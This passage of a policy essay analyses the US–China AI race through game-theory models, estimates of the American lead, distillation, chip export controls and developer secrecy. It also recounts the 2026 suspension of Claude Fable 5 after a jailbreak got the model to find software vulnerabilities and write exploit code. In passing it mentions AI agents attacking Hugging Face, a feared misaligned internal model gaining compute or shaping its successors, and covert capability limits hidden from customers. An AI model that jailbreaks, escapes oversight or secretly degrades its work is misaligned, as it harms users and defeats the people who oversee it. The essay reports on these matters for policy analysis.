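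Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is tempting only if it is likely to change the result. They also qualify the earlier finding about information. In their illustrative settings, states that know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, face a higher risk if decisiveness is above about 6 and a lower risk if it is below that. A state that knows it is far behind may give up instead of gambling, which makes everyone safer. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures and researchers learn what works. If so, openness about capabilities would reduce the risk early in a race and increase it near the end.

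Their example of a race based on ignorance is the American missile programme of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to AGI, the United States could make the same kind of mistake.

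In the model's basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can cause one too, both states become less careful, because each benefits less from its own precautions. This version seems more realistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 although OpenAI had not won a race to AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider democracies, which they assume mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy still takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy, so a country's own caution is a poor guide to how it will behave in a race.

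The lagging state can be as dangerous as the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a laggard that can either wait until it understands a technology better or use a risky version now. It waits if hostility is moderate or it is far behind. If the two states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it uses the risky version, and catching up would then reduce the shared danger. An American policy that keeps China slightly behind and frightened could therefore be riskier than one that leaves it level or far behind.

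### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

In all these models, going fast adds to the danger, so a developer that expects a bad enough disaster will slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher Tan (2026) argues that this restraint fails in the race to AGI. Tan compares the position of a leader, which deploys AGI once it is ready, with that of a follower, which doesn't.

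Suppose that AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it, is safe with a probability of π, costs I to build and costs each side D if it goes wrong. If the leader takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer subtracts one from the other to decide which position it prefers. Only πV − I remains.

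With V at 100, π at 80%, D at 1,000 and I at 10, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so leading is better by 70. Doubling D raises the expected losses to 330 and 400, but leading is still better by 70. Tan calls the range in which developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it includes every V between 12.5 and 262.5. Doubling D widens the range by raising the upper limit to 512.5, while the lower limit stays the same.

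The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than losing 130. A developer that expected its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. The loss from the disaster cancels out only if somebody will deploy anyway, which is the first premise of Amodei's argument.

Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race has already started. He contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the American research organisation RAND, who studied the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of moving first.

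For the disaster to cancel out, both sides' AGI must also be equally dangerous. In the worked example above, it didn't cancel out because a fast developer was four times as likely as a careful one to cause a disaster. Tan's result applies to a developer that believes its own haste doesn't affect the risk. If haste does affect the risk, the size of the disaster matters.

A disaster that would hit everyone can give a developer more reason to race if it thinks it is safer than its rival. If both rivals think this, both will hurry, even though at least one is wrong. Tan calls the extra reason to go first the "saviour premium", which equals the harm from a disaster (D) multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example, where D is 1,000, a developer that puts its own probability at 80% and its rival's at 70% has a premium of 100, which raises the advantage of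 leading from 70 to 170. The premium grows with the harm, so those who worry most about AI may race hardest. Tan thinks that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all reasoned this way.

Racing also makes sense only if the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower received half of the prize, nobody would gain by going first, however valuable AGI was. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 49% would be enough to make both sides wait until deployment was good for them jointly. Tan therefore favours agreements to share the gains, combined with large deposits that a developer would forfeit if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification.

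Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0 rather than −200, so the disaster no longer cancels out when comparing attacking with waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same figures, a country would attack only if V were above 262.5.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This is less convincing because, in his model, a warning shot mainly raises D, which cancels out. A real one would probably also make developers doubt that their own systems were safe, and might persuade each government that the other was now willing to stop.

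### How well do the models fit?

Most of these models have two players, but each bloc contains several competing developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this competition. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In the main scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It falls to 6% if all laboratories follow the same limit on the computing power they use to make models more capable.

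Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model around it, so these figures are not forecasts. In the model, the common rule that suits the laboratories best would allow only 0.06% of their computing power for such research, which no company would accept. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't depend on China. Fear of China may explain why an American company wants to stay ahead of DeepSeek, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic hurry to beat each other.

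Advances also leak to followers, so a developer that sacrifices safety for a few months' lead may soon lose it. In the worked example, this is like lowering the fast developer's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, which makes care the best choice over a much wider range. In Gan's model, laboratories that published every advance immediately would slow down as much as under the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. He notes that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it also helps foreign rivals, an effect his model leaves out. Leaks can also do harm, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues they would bring the second team closer, and a leader that knows it has a close follower takes more risks.

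The models mostly assume that everyone agrees about the danger, but AI developers don't. In the worked example, a developer that thinks going fast carries a 10% risk of disaster, rather than 20%, should always go fast if its e is above 0.14. One that puts the risk at 50% should never go fast against a careful rival, even with an e of 1. If both have an e of 0.3, the optimist will go fast, the pessimist will be careful, and the optimist will win 80% of the time. The developer that worries least about the risk therefore tends to get AGI first, whether or not it is right.

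Real developers make many decisions over several years and can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that keep developing AI until they choose to stop for good. When the danger is high compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, they both stop. If it takes them too long to find out, or if neither trusts the other to be rational, both may carry on indefinitely, which makes a disaster certain.

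In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and start again. At low levels of danger the firms can only end up racing, at middling levels they may race or hold back together, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion, because in this model a firm's pause can reduce the danger and its rival can respond. Holding back together is harder if firms can hide their best models for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

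Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, which can tempt them to gamble, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rivals have slowed down, which gives them a reason to do the same. For Washington and Beijing, a way to check that the other side had paused would be more useful than a precise ranking of each other's models.

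Repeated dealings also allow for bargains. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that both sides keep out of self-interest, in which the lagging country gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But repetition helps only while both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. If one developer could gain a decisive advantage, the last stage would look more like Tan's model, because nobody could punish cheating afterward.

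There is little evidence on how real people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players competed for a prize over at least five rounds, choosing in each round between one safe step and one and a half unsafe steps. Players who fell behind took more risks, which fits the models of desperate laggards. However, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment does not test how people act when a disaster would hit everyone.

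### What each side assumes

Amodei treats the race with other American companies and the race with China as different games. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men were describing the middle case of the worked example, in which each developer should match the others. Amodei's e is much higher for the Chinese Communist Party. He fears permanent rule by an autocracy, so his situation is close to the prisoner's dilemma without a large lead or a reliable way to check on China.

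OpenAI has moved between all three cases. Its Charter's promise to help a careful, value-aligned rival makes sense if e is close to 0 for such a rival. Altman's 2024 op-ed implies a high e and doesn't mention that a democratic country's AGI might also cause a disaster. His later interest in tools for slowing down suggests that he now sees more room for matching.

Aschenbrenner's argument works only if e is high and the race is very decisive, so that a modest lead in AI soon becomes military dominance. Zuckerberg argues for open models on the assumption that any lead will leak to rivals whatever American companies do. Musk founded xAI because he thought that others would build superintelligence anyway and that he could do it better, which is close to Tan's model with the saviour premium added.

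Liang, Wu and Yang seem to assume that speed adds little danger. If fast and careful developers were equally safe in the worked example, even the slightest preference for winning would be enough reason to go fast, without any hostility towards the United States. Persuading these founders that AGI is dangerous might therefore slow them more than persuading them that American intentions are good.

Tegmark assumes the opposite, that racing to AGI almost guarantees a disaster. In that case, being careful is better for every value of e up to 1, even against a rival that races. Amodei and Tegmark both fear a misaligned superintelligence, and Amodei could reach Tegmark's conclusion just by believing that a hurried American AGI was much less likely to be safe, without trusting China any more than he does now.

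## How large is the American lead, and how much slowing would it allow?

Amodei thinks that if democracies slow down by more than America's lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Qian quotes Amodei's passage on this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, then criticises it. By Amodei's reasoning, a two-year lead would allow a good deal of caution and a two-month lead almost none. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead between three and nine months, and they differ partly because they measure different things.

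### Measuring a lead in months

Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. To find the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the best American score was no higher. The gap is the time since that date. Scores within one point count as equal.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap between American and Chinese models averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. In December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months. The gap grows each day until China releases a better model, then drops. A measurement taken the week after a big Chinese release will therefore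 show a much smaller gap than one taken the week before.

Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, which may understate the American lead. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in October, the public gap is six months but the real gap is nine. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk thinks this happens often, because Anthropic and OpenAI tend to hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to the lead, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement.

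Epoch AI's method also measures the gap by the age of the American model that China has now matched. Amodei's argument depends instead on how long China would need to match today's best American model. If American companies gained their last ten points in six months and Chinese companies need nine months to gain the same ten, the gap is six months by Epoch AI's method, but nine months for the purposes of Amodei's argument.

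### Why other estimates are shorter

Many of the shorter estimates come from 2026 and compare open-weight models with closed ones. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This closely approximates a comparison of China with America, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

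The choice of model matters too. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and the gap to be widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects the centre of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap stayed roughly constant. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger than V4 Pro when it came out in July. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

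The percentage gap between models' test scores is a poor measure of how many months one is ahead of the other. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) treats as near parity. But two models that both score close to 100% on an easy test can differ widely on harder problems. Abiri's figure of 2%, which he used to question whether a lead would last, has the same weakness.

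By late 2026 the gap may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the gap, then three to six months, might widen to as much as nine. On one broad index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although a recent change to the index's method had hurt Chinese models slightly. Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate, but it could easily be off by two or three months in either direction.

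### How much lead should the chips buy?

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how large a lead American companies' compute should give them. According to ChinaTalk, the institute estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should be worth about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, reduces this lead by about 6.5 months.

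Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is then worth two doublings. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise claims that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the chips.

The remaining 6.5 months is very close to the gap that Epoch AI measures. The match is encouraging, but other combinations of figures would fit just as well. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that America has nine times as much AI compute as China overall, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. At 3.25 months per doubling, 3.5 times the compute would give a lead of about six months, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain.

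It is also uncertain how many months of lead a given compute advantage provides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from five times the compute and estimates a lead of only three to six months, partly because each country spreads its chips across many companies and uses other than AI.

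Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that Chinese companies are unlikely to make up the difference with better ideas. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so borrowing ideas has not removed their need to test what works.

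### Drafting and distillation

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for everything a follower gains from the leader's work, as a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Chinese companies can read about methods that American laboratories have already proved, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Drafting also includes stealing secrets and finished models. ChinaTalk therefore thinks it is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation.

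Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. It can also be very effective. A small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

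The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such campaigns by Chinese firms. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed over 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. About 13 million of these interactions were MiniMax's and concentrated on coding by AI agents. In September Anthropic attributed over 180 million messages in five months to five Chinese firms, including 151 million to Alibaba.

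These are the companies' own counts, and the companies want the government to act against their competitors. A count of messages also doesn't show how much the messages improved anyone's model. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American firms are presenting a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security. Toner describes the campaigns more modestly, as breaches of the companies' terms of service.

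ByteDance provides better evidence. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and was unlikely to let ByteDance surpass it. The American outlet The Information instead attributed the ban to fear of the White House. If the Chinese report is right, Zhang shares Liang Wenfeng's old worry that China would remain a follower.

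Anthropic has since tightened its defences, and says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. The new measures may reduce its revenue by 5% to 7%, and it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the gap could widen towards 13 months, based on the Institute for Progress's figures. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington quoted by Hindustan Times, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

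### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose American companies lead by seven months and slow to three-quarters of their normal pace, while China continues as before. The lead would shrink by a quarter of a month each month, so it would last 28 months. It would last 14 months if American companies worked at half pace, and seven if they stopped altogether.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If every American company made one six-week delay, it would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China.

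Those results assume that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. Suppose instead that China would be 14 months behind on its own resources, and that drafting always halves that gap, making the actual lead seven months. If American companies work at three-quarters pace, the 14-month gap shrinks by a quarter of a month each month. The actual lead shrinks by only an eighth of a month, because the models that China learns from are also improving more slowly. The lead then lasts 56 months, and a six-week delay shortens the lead by a tenth.

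| Lead today | Six-week delay uses, if China is independent | Six-week delay uses, if drafting closes half the gap | Lead lasts at three-quarters pace, if China is independent | Lead lasts at three-quarters pace, if drafting closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 17% | 16 months | 32 months |
| 7 months | 20% | 10% | 28 months | 56 months |
| 9 months | 15% | 8% | 36 months | 72 months |

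Drafting might instead be worth seven months however close China gets. China would then draw level after 28 months, the same as if it were independent. But drafting could not take it past the leader, because there would be nothing ahead to copy. China would overtake only when its own resources had made up the full 14 months, which again takes until month 56. The later date matters more to someone who fears Chinese dominance, and the earlier one to someone who thinks parity is already dangerous.

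In either version, blocking distillation and every other kind of drafting would immediately double the American lead from seven months to 14, but China would still overtake America in month 56. The larger lead would be worth having in the meantime, but it would not give America more time to slow down.

All of this assumes steady progress, which recursive self-improvement could disrupt. If American companies stayed at three-quarters of their current pace while Chinese companies automated their research and sped up by half, a seven-month lead over an independent China would last about nine months instead of 28. China's chip shortage makes such a speedup harder, since automated researchers need compute to run and to test their ideas.

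The safety rules that legislators have proposed would slow developers far less than working at three-quarters pace. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2025 that the leading American bills, together with the next demands of safety campaigners, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to a 9.8-fold one, a loss of about three days at 3.25 months per doubling.

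### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers two scenarios. In the first, American companies accept limits on what goes into their research, such as the compute they use or how far they let AI automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, if companies gave up half their compute, their lead would eventually fall from 6.5 months to about five, allowing for drafting. If they gave up three-quarters, they would still be about three months ahead.

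Parrack also thinks that America has room to accept limits. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, and he estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. An American laboratory could therefore give up a large share of its chips and still work as fast as a Chinese one. He adds that working at full speed also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026.

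The argument's weak point is that the effect of a cap on automation is harder to estimate than the effect of a cap on compute. If AI's work on its own successors is now the main source of speed, as Amodei believes, giving it up could slow development far more than the number of chips involved would suggest. China might also pool its compute in one national project while American companies stayed divided. If America has nine times as much AI compute as China, matching half of China's total would take less than 6% of America's, but a single American company would still need access to that much.

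In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but spend longer testing each new model before releasing it. If they wait six extra months, Chinese companies also start learning from those models six months later. If drafting again closes half of the distance, now measured to the best public model, the true American lead would grow from seven months to ten, while the lead that outsiders can measure would shrink to four.

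Officials might cancel the release delays because China would appear to be catching up just as it was falling behind. The calculation also fails if China can steal unreleased models or learn about the methods behind them. American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of this money would go to Chinese rivals. The larger problem is that delaying releases does not slow AI down, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. A company could keep using its unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

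### Should America sell China the chips?

The size of the lead also depends on how much compute China can get. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were now "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Anthropic's *2028* argues that Chinese laboratories had stayed close only through talent, gaps in the controls and distillation. In July 2026 the company urged Washington to tighten the rules further (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

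Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, instead thinks America should sell China more chips, so that Chinese developers keep building on American technology. He has warned that China is only "nanoseconds behind" and complains that Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of the controls. His argument has some merit, because a developer who cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to write software for Huawei's, and the money goes to Huawei too. 80,000 Hours points out that the argument also suits Nvidia's business. Anthropic has an interest of its own, because the controls hold back its competitors.

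The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips since January 2025. That month, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to many of them. The chip industry called the rule unworkable, and three Baltic members of NATO objected to how it treated them, according to Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. In April, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits. It dropped the Biden rule in May and allowed H20 sales again that summer. In January 2026 it approved sales of the better H200, and in November it moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting American chips.

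Loopholes have made it hard to judge how well the export controls work. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, with renting as the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. In 2026 Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a type normally used for gaming and design, which falls just under the export limits.

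Enforcing chip export controls seems to work when governments try it. After Washington threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases in late 2026 because it could get fewer advanced chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the results can look disappointing because controls hold back a whole industry more than any one training run. China can therefore still produce an impressive model while having far too few chips to serve customers and run experiments.

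Chinese substitutes for foreign AI hardware are improving from a low base. Huawei could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower parts for the rest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's newest system for linking chips carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's, though the gap was narrowing. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but American officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. In its report on V4, DeepSeek doesn't say which chips it used, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

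Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 is the best evidence against Huang. The Chinese government evidently doesn't intend to stay dependent, so American sales would probably not stop it from backing Huawei, but they would add to China's compute in the meantime. By the Institute for Progress's figures, doubling Chinese laboratories' compute would gain them 3.25 months, more than twice what they would gain from a six-week American delay.

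Huang's argument would be stronger if Huawei were about to catch up anyway, because America would then be giving up sales and influence to gain very little time. The position of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is harder to understand, because he argued that every month of the lead counts, yet pushed to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

### How large a lead would be enough?

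Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible if export controls slow China more than America slows itself. But the goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify when a government may start using that lead to slow down.

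Qian, a researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks people fear China less because of measured gaps than because of advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as America but cannot turn it into AI without chips. People also worry about Chinese researchers going home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. If Qian is right, a 13-month lead might feel no safer than a seven-month one.

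Parrack suggests something closer to a stopping rule. America could devote, say, twice as much compute to AI research as China does, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Washington would then have a target, if it could find out roughly how much compute China was using.

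## Does rivalry make AI companies more secretive?

The US government cannot easily find out how much compute Chinese laboratories use, and the Chinese government knows little about American companies' unreleased models. Rivalry gives developers on both sides reasons to withhold this information. In 2026, though, governments caused much of the new secrecy, sometimes over companies' objections.

### Four things a developer can hide

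Secrecy about a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, has different effects from secrecy about its dangers.

| What the developer hides | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, which can charge for access and withdraw it; the public, if the model would help attackers | Users who want to run or adapt the model themselves; independent researchers |
| Research methods | The leader, which is harder to copy | Followers, and scientists who could have built on the work |
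| An unreleased model's existence or abilities | The developer, which avoids scrutiny and can surprise competitors | Governments, rivals and the public, who have to guess |
| Safety findings | The developer's reputation; the public, if the finding would work as instructions for an attack | Users, and other developers who may repeat the mistake |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, made similar distinctions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. He was more worried about openness on source code, science and perhaps capabilities, because it narrows the gap between competitors. Suppose a precaution would delay the leader by four months. A leader seven months ahead can take it and still finish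 first, but a leader whose rival has used published methods to get within two months would lose the race by taking it.

A lead helps only if the leader spends the extra months on safety. Bostrom also expected openness to make it less likely that one group would control the technology, which matters to anyone who distrusts the leader.

Apollo Research, a British laboratory that tests models for deception, described the other side of the trade-off in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Companies use their newest models internally first, often for AI research, under far fewer rules than apply to a public release. Charlotte Stix and her colleagues at Apollo feared that a misaligned model could influence its successors or gain access to more computers before anyone outside the company knew it existed. They also feared that a company could keep control of its models and use automated research to become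 enormously powerful without the public or the government noticing. They wanted companies to set rules for who may use such models and for what, and to share key facts with selected government agencies.

Bostrom worries mostly about companies sharing their methods, while Apollo worries about them not disclosing their models' abilities and dangers. A company could therefore address both concerns by keeping its training methods secret and telling a government what the resulting model can do. In practice, methods and abilities are hard to separate, because rivals who learn that something is possible have a better idea of where to direct their research.

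Secrecy about abilities also encourages rivals to assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that by July 2026, worries about American models such as Mythos, which only selected partners could use, had added to Beijing's efforts to protect its own models.

### Hiding the reasoning, and choosing the customers

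Rivalry makes AI companies more secretive most directly in how they defend against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is valuable training material for a competitor. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI therefore hide the full reasoning from customers and use software to flag attempts to extract it. According to OpenAI, testers who try to recover the hidden text now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

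Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't completely stop competitors from learning from it. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming work less well than mathematics. When an AI agent edits files and runs tests, the customer's own computer usually carries out the steps, so the customer can record them. A competitor can then train a model on those steps and check the code by running it.

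Hiding a model's written reasoning from rivals such as DeepSeek also makes it harder for outsiders to check the model's safety. The reasoning is one of the few places where they might notice an attempt to cheat, and university researchers lose access to it too unless the company makes an exception for them.

Companies also choose their customers by nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by groups based in China or other countries where it does not sell, even if the companies themselves are based elsewhere. Resellers in China get around such rules by routing requests through foreign servers, and some also sell their users' prompts and the models' replies as training data.

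Anthropic briefly went further with Fable 5 by hiding limits on what the model could do. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company gave up these limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers who don't know about a limit may blame their own work or trust a poor result, whereas an open refusal lets them go elsewhere.

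### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, said the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

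The Commerce Department's letter was private. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, explained its legal basis. The department can notify a single company that one of its products needs an export licence, and it can treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Biden administration had also written export controls on AI models, but it generally exempted foreigners inside the country from its controls on new technologies. The Trump administration was not enforcing those model controls when it imposed its own. McGuire found it absurd that Canadians could not use Fable 5 while loopholes still let American chips reach China.

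The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic learned that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the administration by phone.

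Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the code. If so, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not already get from China. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it also says that the government's testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

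Reports conflict about what happened before the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans. Axios, as quoted by 9to5Mac, reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. The talks were private, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic ignored a warning or never received one.

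Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", and its spokesman said the aim was to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and customers regained access the next day.

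In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on misuse before publication. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The episode made Anthropic more open, mainly towards Washington. The company still objected to the procedure, arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

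### The intervention over GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman told employees that the government would approve access customer by customer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies.

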